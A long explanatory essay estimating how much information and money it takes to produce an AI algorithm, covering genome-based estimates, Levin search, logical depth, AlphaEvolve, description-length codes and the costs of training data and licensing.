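The futurist Ray Kurzweil gets a lower figure. He starts with the genome's 800 million bytes, compresses them to 50 million by removing redundancy, and assigns half of that to the brain. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* gives his conclusion as 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code. In an earlier essay, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he put the useful information in the whole genome at 23 million bytes, and his example of redundancy was Alu, a sequence that the genome repeats hundreds of thousands of times. But Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and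 life*, estimates that all the copies of Alu make up about 11% of human DNA, far less than the 94% reduction Kurzweil needs. Removing other repeats would shrink the total further, but to reach 50 million bytes he probably has to discard DNA because it seems useless, which is not lossless compression.

The smallest estimates cover only the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Franz quotes a 2008 estimate by Berglas that multiplies the genome's 715 megabytes by 10% (the share of genes that affect intelligence), 1.5% (the share of DNA that codes for genes) and 1% (the difference between the two species in those regions). This gives 11 kilobytes. The 10% is a guess, and the 1.5% ignores the DNA that controls when genes are active. Franz acknowledges that the result may be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

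In his own, more elaborate method, Smith treats development as a chain along which information passes from DNA to a grown person, and looks for the narrowest link. He chooses the proteome, by which he means the network of reactions among the proteins and other chemicals in a cell. Someone who had the equations for this network and the starting amount of each chemical could in principle calculate the rest of development, so Smith counts the bits needed to write down both.

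Smith's simpler model has 33,000 chemicals: 23,000 proteins and a round 10,000 others. He assumes that two other chemicals directly affect each one, and specifying which two takes 0.66 million bits. The strengths of these effects take 48 bits per chemical, or 1.58 million bits, and the starting amounts take 5 bits each, or 0.16 million, for a total of 2.4 million bits. A second model also counts the pieces of RNA that cells cut and splice, which raises the number of chemicals to 414,800 and the total to 32.4 million bits. Smith divides both totals by 50, because human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98% similar, and gets 6 and 81 kilobytes. He considers each figure reliable to within a factor of four.

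Smith's calculation contains a small mistake. For D chemicals, his formula for the network is D × log₂(D(D − 1)/2), which gives 0.96 million bits for the simpler model, but he reports 0.66 million, which is what the natural logarithm would give. With base 2 throughout, the final estimates are about 7 and 93 kilobytes, so the mistake matters little compared with his assumptions.

Smith also checks his result against the chimpanzee genome. It differs from the human one by about 35 million single-letter changes and 5 million insertions or deletions. He keeps the 2% that fall outside apparently useless DNA, allows 10 bits for each, and gets 8 million bits. He halves this once or twice, because only some of these changes affect proteins and because about half of them happened on the chimpanzee's side. Neural Networks and Deep Learning

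The paper's appendix makes a more generous estimate. It starts from 125 million differing base pairs, or 250 million bits, and assumes for the sake of argument that half of these concern the brain.

| Estimate of the human–chimpanzee difference | Length |
|---|---|
| Neural Networks and Deep Learning, half of all differing base pairs | 16 megabytes |
| Smith, from the chimpanzee genome | 250 to 500 kilobytes |
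| Smith, proteome with RNA pieces | 81 kilobytes |
| Berglas, as Franz quotes him | 11 kilobytes |
| Smith, proteome without RNA pieces | 6 kilobytes |

The largest figure is about 2,600 times the smallest, although all five are supposed to measure roughly the same thing. A more serious problem is that they all describe only the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which would be useful only to a developer who already had a chimpanzee brain to start from, and no AI developer does. Chimpanzees see, move, remember and learn, and much of what makes human intelligence possible may be in what the two species share. Smith's totals before dividing by 50, about 300 kilobytes and 4 megabytes, avoid this problem and are still small.

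### Kurzweil, Myers and what a brain learns

In August 2010, Kurzweil's use of the genome led to a public dispute with the biologist PZ Myers. Kurzweil had claimed that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears", as Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes him, because its design is in the genome. Myers replied, in a post that Gizmodo carried, that the genome is a set of molecular tools with some conditional logic that lets cells respond to their surroundings, and doesn't contain the brain's design. He said the brain develops through interactions among cells, and that biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions.

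Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome. He was arguing against people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code, and he claimed only that the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, rejected this too. He argued that if later events add information to a process, the information present at the start doesn't limit the information in the result, just as nobody can work out how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on an Intel processor by counting its transistors.

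Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the things that can happen to a seed. The description length of an adult brain is at most the sum of several parts, up to a constant:

adult brain ≤ genome + rules for reading it + chance events + experience

Interactions among cells, however intricate, don't need to be counted separately, because they follow from the genome, the rules and the surroundings, much as the digits of π follow from a short program. They also don't reduce the information needed to specify a useful design. If an organism needs a feature that takes 100 bits to specify, a random genome will produce it about once in 2^100 tries, no matter how complicated the process of growth is.

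Chance adds information, but mostly information that nobody needs to reproduce. Myers points out that every pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, is unique. Where these differences are accidental, an engineer could substitute other random numbers. Some may instead record what a person has learned, in which case they come from experience and the genome doesn't limit them. Myers's processor illustrates this, since people wrote its operating systems and games and loaded them from outside.

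Myers is right about the adult brain, and Kurzweil has a reasonable case about the machinery that learns, if the rules for reading the genome are short. The learning machinery is more relevant to AI. During the dispute, ewjordan (2010) made a related point by asking what the 50 million bytes imply for an AI that is as intelligent as a human but need not work the same way.

However, machinery and experience can't be sharply separated. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) objects that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with the environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organize itself, and the language areas need to hear language. The post also questions whether Kurzweil can treat the cortex as one module repeated a billion times, since each copy has its own meaningful connections to the rest of the brain and the body. If experience supplies part of the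 basic design, an AI developer has to supply an equivalent, usually training data.

How much experience that would take is very uncertain. qudent allows 150 megabytes for the language that a child hears before age ten, and concludes that genome and experience together total less than 300 megabytes. This assumes that language contains nearly everything important that a child learns from seeing and handling things. Smith, by contrast, estimates that 4 × 10^15 bits of visual information enter a person's eyes over a lifetime, though the person retains very little of it.

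Smith's estimate of how much people retain starts from experiments by the psychologist Thomas Landauer. People who had never read a passage correctly guessed 48% of its missing words, and people who had read it guessed 63%. Landauer took the logarithm of the ratio, about 0.4 bits per word, as the amount readers remembered. He combined this with reading speed, similar results for pictures and an allowance for forgetting to estimate that people retain about 10^9 bits over a lifetime. Smith thinks Landauer measured information badly and that 10^10 bits is closer. That is 1.25 gigabytes, somewhat more than the entire genome, and Smith's range for human memory extends to a thousand times that amount.

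Biologists also have some evidence on whether the brain relies on one general learning procedure. In 2000, Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported redirecting the signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. The area developed a map of visual directions, less orderly than the usual one but clearly similar, and the ferrets could see with it, at least crudely. This suggests that different parts of the cortex learn in similar ways. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued instead that intelligence comes from many separate mechanisms, citing the hundreds of brain regions with different structures. Neural Networks and Deep Learning finds neither case decisive. Its author hopes for a simple algorithm but doesn't expect anyone to find one shorter than a thousand lines.

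Karpathy's 200 lines of code don't settle that question. They contain a method for training language models, but the model they train on a list of names generates only names.

### Legg's theorem

A mathematical result seems to count against short algorithms altogether. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. Legg gives it unlimited time, memory and data, and asks how long a program has to be to learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits. The answer is about n bits:

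if p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n.

The proof takes any predictor p and builds a sequence from its predictions. If p predicts 1, the next digit is 0, and vice versa, so p gets every digit wrong. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of p and an instruction to flip its predictions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must be complex enough that the sequence built against it has complexity above n.

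This rules out a short program that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity, but a short program can still learn many things far more complex than itself. A predictor of a few lines can learn any repeating pattern, even if the repeated block is a million random digits. The theorem concerns a predictor's length before it sees the sequence. A language model with a terabyte of weights isn't a short predictor in this sense, even if a short program trained it, because most of its length came from data.

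Legg also proves that the sequences behind the theorem are very hard to compute. A single short predictor learns any sequence for which some program reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, then predicts the next digit using the first program whose output matches the digits so far. The processes an AI is likely to meet probably run well within the 2^n limit, so Legg's theorem gives little reason to think that a short learning algorithm is impossible.

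But the short predictor is useless in practice. After only 100 digits it would need up to 2^202 steps, or about 6 × 10^60, while the run that costs $2.2 million uses 10^24. A companion paper by Smith describes short programs that would count as universally intelligent but would also take an enormous time to do anything interesting. In these cases a shorter algorithm requires more hardware.

Legg also shows that, beyond a complexity of perhaps 1,000 bits, no consistent set of mathematical axioms is enough to prove that any particular predictor learns everything up to that complexity. Very general predictors may exist, but researchers can't find them by proof alone, so Legg expects the work to become mainly experimental, which bears on research costs.

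### Copying the weights

Weights are the longest of the three candidates and cost the most to produce, but they are quick and cheap to copy. Sending Kimi K2's terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second and costs $90 at nine cents per gigabyte, a common list price for moving data out of a cloud.

Producing the same file cost millions. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and K2 uses 32 billion of its parameters at a time. With 15.5 trillion tokens, that makes

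6 × 32 × 10^9 × 15.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

This comes to about $6.7 million on H800 chips, the type Moonshot used, by Denain and Wu's conversion at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. The first copy therefore cost around 75,000 times as much as the second, even without counting experiments, salaries or data.

A copy of a model's weights includes everything the model learned. Biology has no equivalent, because copying a genome passes on the machinery for learning, but each child has to learn to speak from scratch.

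Running the copy requires accelerators that can hold the weights in their own memory. At 8 bits per parameter, K2 needs 1,000 gigabytes, which takes at least six B200 chips with 192 gigabytes each. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, six chips cost $180,000 to $240,000, not including servers and networking. At 4 bits per parameter, three chips could hold the model, for half the price.

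## Why a short algorithm can be expensive to find

Copying weights or a training program takes little work because somebody has already found them. Finding an algorithm takes far more. A procedure from algorithmic information theory, published by the mathematician Leonid Levin in 1973, can find any program whose output is easy to check. Its running time grows in proportion to 2^L, where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit doubles the search time.

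### Levin's universal search

Levin search looks for solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, such as the prime factors of a large number, by trying every possible program as a solver. It can't run each program to the end before starting the next, because some never halt and no general test identifies them in advance. So it divides its time among them, giving a program p of l(p) bits a share of 2^(−l(p)). The shares add up to at most 1 as long as no valid program is the beginning of another.

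Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version for an ordinary computer. It starts with t = 2 and works in phases:

1. Run every program of up to log₂ t bits for t × 2^(−l(p)) steps.
2. If a program's output passes the check, stop.
3. Otherwise double t and start again.

Take a program of 10 bits that solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. When t is 2^19, the program gets 512 steps, which isn't enough. In the next phase it gets 1,024 and finishes. A phase takes at most t steps, and since t doubles each time, all the phases together take less than twice as long as the last one. The total is at most 2.1 million steps, for a program that needs only 1,000. In general,

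search time < 2^(L+1) × t*

where t* is the time that the fastest program needs to produce and check its answer. (A program that just misses one phase can take up to twice as long as this formula allows, which matters little next to 2^L.)

Computer scientists call 2^L a constant because it stays the same however large the number to be factored. Levin search is therefore as fast as the best possible program, up to a constant factor, but that factor accounts for nearly all of the computation's cost.

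A related measure, Levin complexity, adds length and running time together:

Kt(x) = the smallest l(p) + log₂ t for which p prints x within t steps

One extra bit of length counts as much as a doubling of the running time, so a computer that is twice as fast can search programs one bit longer in the same time. This is the closest the theory comes to a conversion rate between hardware and algorithm length.

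Hutter's algorithm, from *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from a program that already does the job, however slowly, and searches for a proof that some faster program does the same. By Chedid's account, the result runs within a factor of 5 of the fastest such program's provable time limit. But the search adds a fixed running time proportional to 2^l(f), where l(f) is the length of the proof, so the algorithm still takes exponential time. Chedid claims that the slowdown in his own variation grows only with the square of l(f). However, his algorithm writes out only t × 2^(−l(f)) characters of each proof in a phase, so t has to become exponentially large before a proof is complete.

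In a 2010 paper listed in ECCC's *Reports tagged with Universal Search*, Luca Trevisan asks whether the slowdown could be polynomial in program length, for example L² instead of 2^L. One reason to doubt it is that the solution to any puzzle can be produced by a short, fast program that just prints it. If the slowdown were polynomial, Levin search would find this program quickly, and every problem with easily checked solutions would be easy to solve. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists don't believe.

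### Conceptual jump size

Levin's search gives equal time to all programs of the same length, as if they were equally promising. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, written in the 1980s, Solomonoff (2013) extends the idea to a searcher who has some notion of where to look. He imagines a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but bets differ in price and in the chance of winning. The cheapest strategy, on average, is to take the bets in order of chance divided by price, highest first. In a search, the price corresponds to the time t it takes to generate and test a candidate, and the chance corresponds to the probability p that the searcher gives the candidate beforehand. Solomonoff shows that the search takes less than about 2t/p, where t and p are the values for the candidate that solves the problem.

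He called t/p the conceptual jump size, which reduces to Levin's result when p = 2^(−L). According to Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, he also considered dollars a good measure of search cost, calculated as equipment cost multiplied by time. The cost of a discovery is then roughly the cost of testing the right answer once, divided by the probability the searcher assigned to it in advance.

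Solomonoff lists ways to reduce t and increase p. Better hardware reduces t, whether it is a faster computer or several computers sharing the work. Knowing which sequences of operations are used frequently helps increase p, because those sequences can be given short codes. *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, on his website, credits Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, with making larger conceptual jumps possible. By the formula, though, a computer a thousand times faster extends the jump by only 10 bits.

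### What a training budget could find blindly

A frontier training run takes on the order of 10^26 operations, or about 2^86. At the earlier price of $2.2 million for 10^24, that costs $220 million. How far the same budget would go in a blind search depends on the cost of testing each candidate:

| Operations per candidate | Number of candidates | Length of programs the search can exhaust |
|---|---|---|
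| 1 | 10^26 | about 11 bytes |
| 10^12 | 10^14 | under 6 bytes |
| 10^24 (a full training run) | 100 | under 7 bits |

The last row is the most realistic for a training program, because developers can't judge how good the program is until it has trained a model. Small test runs are cheaper, but developers then have to guess whether the results will hold at full scale.

Even in the first row, making the program one byte longer multiplies the cost by 256, from $220 million to $56 billion. A second byte raises it to $14 trillion. A search for a one-kilobyte program would have to cover about 10^2,408 candidates.

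Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, works out the limit of an exhaustive search by the whole universe, using the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe may have performed no more than 10^120 operations so far. At one operation per candidate, that is enough to guarantee finding any program of up to about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, while Karpathy's microgpt is about 8 kilobytes.

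These figures somewhat overstate the difficulty, because many programs do the same job. The variable names in microgpt are arbitrary, for example, and a more compact language would shorten the code. But even at a hundredth of its size, microgpt would still be 80 bytes long.

### A short program that searches for intelligence

A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, can be described in very few bits without knowing how to build one. A search program could go through all possible programs in order of length, test each on hard problems, and print the first one that solves them. It could check solutions without having the answers in advance by requiring proofs, which are easier to check than to find, or predictions, which can be compared with what later happens. The search program would probably take up less than a megabyte. Since its output is the superintelligence, the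 Kolmogorov complexity of the superintelligence can't exceed the search program's length by more than a constant.

This argument works if such a program exists and the test identifies it. The search must also divide its time among programs, as Levin's does, or the first one that never halts will block it. But the argument doesn't help a developer, because even if the superintelligence were only one kilobyte long, the search would take around 10^2,408 attempts, each including time for the candidate to learn.

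The search also needs a test that a program can't pass just by storing the answers. An exam of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each has an answer key of 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. A program that prints the key would pass, and the search would find it long before reaching any learning program the size of microgpt. To prevent this, the exam would have to contain more information than the program it is meant to find, or use new, randomly drawn questions for each candidate program.

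This search needs a measure of intelligence that applies to any machine, and Legg and Hutter (2007) propose a formal one in *Universal Intelligence*. They point out that a tester can't assume an arbitrary machine understands instructions, and so has to guide it with rewards, as psychologists do with animals. The score then depends partly on how fast the machine works out the task. They also note that computers can play chess largely by brute force, so success at a task that is hard for people may show little about intelligence. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adds that Levin search assumes candidates are quick to verify, which fails when the tasks or the candidates involve chance, since a single success may be luck.

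A developer who also wants the superintelligence to act in people's interests has to include a test for that. Nobody knows how long such a test would be, so the estimate of less than a megabyte applies only to a superintelligence with unspecified goals.

### Logical depth, energy and volume

The physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth, a measure based on running time, which Kolmogorov complexity does not include. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) describes the logical depth of a string as essentially the time a general-purpose computer needs to run the shortest program that generates it.

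That version is fragile because a program a few bits longer might be far faster. Bennett (2012) therefore uses two numbers in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. He treats the excess bits as arbitrary assumptions about how the object came about, so any quick explanation of a deep object requires many of them.

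A row of zeros is shallow, and so is a random string, since the shortest program for a random string just prints it. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett gives the second million digits of π as a possible example of a deep string. They look random, but a short program can produce them by calculating π and discarding the first million digits. The example is tentative because nobody has ruled out an equally short program that runs much faster. Bennett also considers fossils deep, because they are plausible only as the result of a long evolution.

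Whether a language model's weights are deep is less clear. Kimi K2's training data is several times longer than its weights, so the shortest description of the weights may well be close to the file itself, which a computer can print quickly. But Bennett also calls an object deep relative to x if every nearly shortest program that computes it from x is slow. The weights are plausibly deep relative to their training data, because the short program that computes them from that data takes about 3 × 10^24 operations.

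Özkural combines depth with Levin's result. For a process that generates data, such as a source of questions and answers,

time to discover the process < logical depth × 2^(H+1)

where H is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the process. The first factor is the cost of running the right program once, and the second is the cost of not knowing which program it is. In AI development, the first corresponds to a training run and the second to all the attempts that didn't work. The code laboratory in the thought experiment, which receives the training program as a gift, saves the second factor but still has to pay the first.

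He also replaces time with two physical quantities. The volume of a computation is the space it occupies multiplied by the time it occupies that space, which is similar to chip-hours. The energy of a computation is what its operations and memory consume. Blind search multiplies both by about 2^H, just as it does time. At room temperature, an ordinary computer must use at least about 3 × 10^(−21) joules to erase a bit, a minimum called Landauer's limit. If each candidate required erasing just one bit, a blind search for a 25-byte program would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in almost 400,000 years.

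Depth also resembles development cost in that copying adds little to either. Bennett proves a slow growth law, under which no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, and copying is a fast process. A single bacterium in a flask of sterile nutrient soon fills it with descendants, but the full flask is hardly deeper than the first bacterium. Similarly, a second copy of a model's weights costs far less than the first.

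Depth is hard to measure, though. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (Mondol, 2021) uses depth to define the value of a creative work, and describes how a sceptic could check a claim that an object took great effort to make. The sceptic, given the program that supposedly made the object, has to run the whole program to confirm the output, and has to try every shorter program to confirm that none does the same job as fast. Mondol's argument also suggests that nobody can work out from a file of weights alone how much computation its developer needed.

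### Searches that use existing knowledge

Researchers look for AI algorithms by combining parts they already know to work, not by trying random strings of bits, and Solomonoff's formula shows how much this helps. In one of his examples, a machine has to learn what the sign means in expressions like "35, 41, +: 76". It writes programs in a language of seven symbols, three for the parts of the input and four for arithmetic operations. The correct program, which takes the first number, takes the second and adds them, has three symbols, so its initial probability is 1 in 343. After a number of such problems, the machine has learned that the first two symbols are nearly always the same and that the third depends on the sign. The probability of the correct program is then close to 1, on the same hardware.

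Larger programs also benefit from reuse. A 1,000-byte program has 8,000 bits when written out in full. If it consists of ten 100-byte routines that are all in a library of 1,024 known routines, each choice takes 10 bits, so the whole program takes 100. That still leaves 2^100 candidates, which is more than 10^30 and beyond the budget of 10^26 operations. If experience narrows each choice to eight likely routines, 30 bits are enough, and the search has about a billion candidates. *The New AI* describes a program that learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, by reusing code from simpler tasks.

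Feedback on partial success helps even more than a library. If the searcher can score each of the ten choices separately, it needs at most 10 × 1,024 tests, about 10,000, instead of 2^100. The number of tests grows exponentially only with the number of parts that have to be right at the same time.

Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making small adjustments, gets this kind of feedback for every weight at once. Kimi K2's weights file has 8 × 10^12 bits, so a blind search would have to choose among 2^(8 × 10^12) possible files. Training found a good one in about 3 × 10^24 operations. Very many other files would have worked about as well, but surely not enough to make random guessing feasible. But gradient descent needs a measure of error that changes smoothly. Changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it, and the error message doesn't show which change would have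 improved it. So gradient descent can find weights, but the training program has to come from people or from some other kind of search.

Evolution is one such search, and it works without gradients. It copies genomes with random changes and keeps those that reproduce best. Random guessing would take about 2^100 tries to find the 100-bit feature mentioned earlier. Natural selection can find it in a number of trials roughly proportional to the number of bits if each correct bit helps a little on its own, but it does no better than chance if nothing helps until all 100 are in place. The amount of search needed to evolve intelligence therefore depends on how many of the intermediate stages were useful. The variety of animals with simpler brains suggests that many were. However, any species that asks this question lives on a planet where the search succeeded, so our own existence is weak evidence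 about how often it fails. Some forecasters use the total computation of evolution as a generous estimate of how much computation finding AI could take.

### Data as a source of better guesses

A language model makes much better guesses than a random number generator, because it has seen a great deal of code. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, work out how much data can help in problems where a program can check the answer. They find that the greatest possible speed-up from training on a dataset D is

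log₂ (speed-up) = I(h : D)

where h is the solution and I(h : D) is the algorithmic mutual information, the number of bits that D saves in describing h. Each bit that the data shares with the solution halves the search time. If the data saves 50 of the 100 bits in the library example, the search shrinks from 10^30 candidates to about 10^15.

They also derive how this gain grows with the amount of data. Suppose that a solution is a chain of T reasoning steps and the model has trained on n tokens. Under a conjecture about human-written text called Hilberg's law, which has one parameter β between 0 and 1,

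log (speed-up) = T^β − β × T ÷ n^(1−β)

With illustrative values of β = 0.5 and T = 10,000, the logarithm of the speed-up is 50 for 10,000 tokens, 95 for a million and 99.5 for a hundred million, and it can never exceed 100. Most of the gain for a solution of this length comes from the first million tokens. Longer solutions have a higher ceiling and keep benefiting from more data.

Achille and Soatto warn that a model with a reward signal and unlimited computation can solve problems by brute force without learning anything that transfers to other problems. They therefore argue for measuring success per unit of time or computation, since accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model used insight or brute force.

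### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies these ideas to the discovery of algorithms. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version automatically. AlphaEvolve then gives Google's Gemini language models some of the best earlier versions from a database, and the models propose changes. It runs the evaluator on each new version, stores the promising ones, and repeats the process. The language models provide the good guesses, and the database preserves partial successes, as evolution does.

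Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Some of its results saved money. A new rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and faster code for one operation cut Gemini's training time by 1%. On a training run that costs $100 million, 1% is worth $1 million.

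Google DeepMind published no dollar cost for these searches, but it reported that thousands of samples from the language models were enough, compared with millions for FunSearch, an earlier system of the same kind. A blind search for 100 lines of code, at 40 bytes per line, would have 2^32,000 possibilities, whereas several thousand samples is about 2^12. This comparison overstates AlphaEvolve's efficiency, because AlphaEvolve starts from working code and the sample count leaves out the cost of training Gemini, which can be spread over any number of later searches.

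The evaluator is the main limit on what such a system can find. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* notes that Levin search automatically penalises results that are hard to test, because testing time counts towards t. Slow tests limit these systems in the same way. Checking a matrix multiplication takes a fraction of a second, so AlphaEvolve can try many guesses that fail. Testing whether a new training method works at full scale takes a full training run, and at millions of dollars per run, a few thousand guesses would cost billions.

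## What training data costs, and whether it belongs to the algorithm

The code laboratory in the thought experiment has a training program but no data to train on. A description of the finished system has to include either the training data or the weights. A cost estimate should count the data only once, because the price of the finished weights already includes the cost of the data used to train them.

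### Two-part codes

Statisticians have a standard way to divide a description between a model and its data. Under the minimum description length principle, as explained by Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number that describe the data with the hypothesis's help. The better H predicts the data, the smaller L(D|H) becomes, because the second part only has to supply what H gets wrong.

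One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 digits with about four times as many zeros as ones. Suppose it has exactly 8,000 zeros and 2,000 ones, in no particular order. Written out in full, it takes 10,000 bits. Now take the hypothesis that each digit has a 20% chance of being a one. An efficient code spends −log₂ P bits on an outcome with probability P, which is 0.3219 bits for a zero and 2.3219 bits for a one, so

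L(D|H) = 8,000 × 0.3219 + 2,000 × 2.3219 ≈ 7,219 bits

Stating how many ones there are takes another 14 bits, for a total of 7,233 bits. At the other extreme, a hypothesis could contain the entire sequence. L(D|H) would then be zero, but L(H) would be 10,000 bits, so the code would save nothing.

For a language model, H is the weights and D is the training text. Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens come to about 5 × 10^14 bits at the usual 8 bits per letter. If the model predicted its text well enough to need only 1 bit per letter, the text would take 6 × 10^13 bits, and the weights would add 8 × 10^12. The total would be about a seventh of the original size. The weights would make up 11% of it, and the other 89% would be detail in the text that the model can't predict.

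Data can also be encoded without sending the network's weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol between Alice and Bob, who start with the same training procedure and the same untrained network. Alice sends the data in blocks, encoding each block with the network trained on all the earlier ones. Bob has already decoded those blocks, so he can train an identical network, with the same weights, and use it to decode the next block. In the paper's setting, both people already have the inputs, such as photographs, and Alice sends only the labels.

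In the example with zeros and ones, Alice and Bob could predict each digit from the share of ones so far, starting the count with an imaginary zero and an imaginary one. The sequence then takes about 7,226 bits, 7 more than if they had known the 20% share beforehand. Yang and colleagues call this difference the regret. They prove that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights under a code matched to the training procedure.

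Whether training data belongs to the algorithm depends on whether "algorithm" means the method of learning or the finished system, but somebody has to supply the data in either case.

### Scraped text and licences

Web crawling is perhaps the most common source of data for AI, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, and it costs very little. Kimi K2's training text would fill about 60 terabytes, and moving them out of a cloud costs around $5,600 at the list price used earlier for the weights. Collecting and filtering the text costs more, because a raw crawl is much larger than what developers keep.

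Free text may be running out. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) puts the limit for public internet text at around 15 trillion tokens, about the size of K2's dataset. But *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) says current datasets are a small fraction of the text on the internet. Both papers cite the same 2024 forecast, so they probably differ in how much low-quality text they count.

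Developers also license material from its owners. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected reported prices, including these:

| Material and buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|
| News Corp articles, OpenAI | over $250 million for five years |
| Reddit posts, Google | about $60 million a year |
| New York Times articles, Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| Wiley's scientific content, several buyers | $23 million |
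| HarperCollins non-fiction, Microsoft | $5,000 a title, half of it for the author |
| Freepik images, unnamed buyers | 2–4 cents an image |
| Unpublished video, OpenAI and Meta | $1–4 a minute |

These prices don't scale up to a whole training set. For a book of 70,000 words, $5,000 is about 7 cents a word. At that rate, Kimi K2's dataset of about 12 trillion words (assuming three words to every four tokens) would cost over $800 billion. No developer would pay that much, because although it needs books, it can do without almost any particular one. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out that the marginal value of a single work in a huge dataset is often close to zero.

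An owner can sell the same data more than once. Meta agreed in 2026 to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years, and may train on its archives, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's contract with OpenAI as exclusive, which is hard to reconcile with the Meta deal.

Some of this money pays for things other than training. The Washington Post's agreement with OpenAI lets ChatGPT show summaries and quotations with links, and doesn't mention training, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, says training is becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). But new deals keep coming. *Anthropic Just Paid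 a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, after years of relying on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission.

### The Anthropic settlement

The largest known payment over training data is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. A federal court in California gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Silicon Canals reports that the court's list has 482,460 works, so the settlement comes to about $3,000 per work before costs. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027. Several appeals are pending, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic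 Settlement Update* (2026).

Anthropic's wrongdoing was getting the books from pirates, so $3,000 is not the market price of training on a book. Judge William Alsup had ruled earlier in the case that AI companies may train on books they bought legally, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). At $20 a copy, one copy of every book on the list would have cost less than $10 million, plus the cost of scanning.

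It isn't clear that the money relates to data that any product used. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the books as training material for Claude. But the Authors Guild reports that Anthropic has said neither pirated collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially.

Legal risk could still make data expensive. Alsup's ruling is one judge's decision, and dozens of other copyright cases against AI companies are under way. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, or $72 billion for the same list. Courts have warned that such large totals may violate due process, so the maximum is unlikely, but the same books could cost anywhere from $10 million to $72 billion depending on the law.

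### Expert work and training environments

Developers also pay people to create new training material. Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with specialists in various fields, had annual revenue of about $450 million in 2025, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. At $50 an hour, this would pay for at most 9 million hours of work, or about 4,500 people working full time for a year. Mercor keeps a share of the revenue, which reduces the hours it could pay for, and higher wages would reduce them further.

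A growing part of the spending goes to environments for reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a task, a grader scores its attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful strategies more likely. The environment is the software the model works in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, which has the same role as the evaluator in AlphaEvolve. An environment is therefore partly code and partly data, and it contains few finished examples because the model produces those through its attempts.

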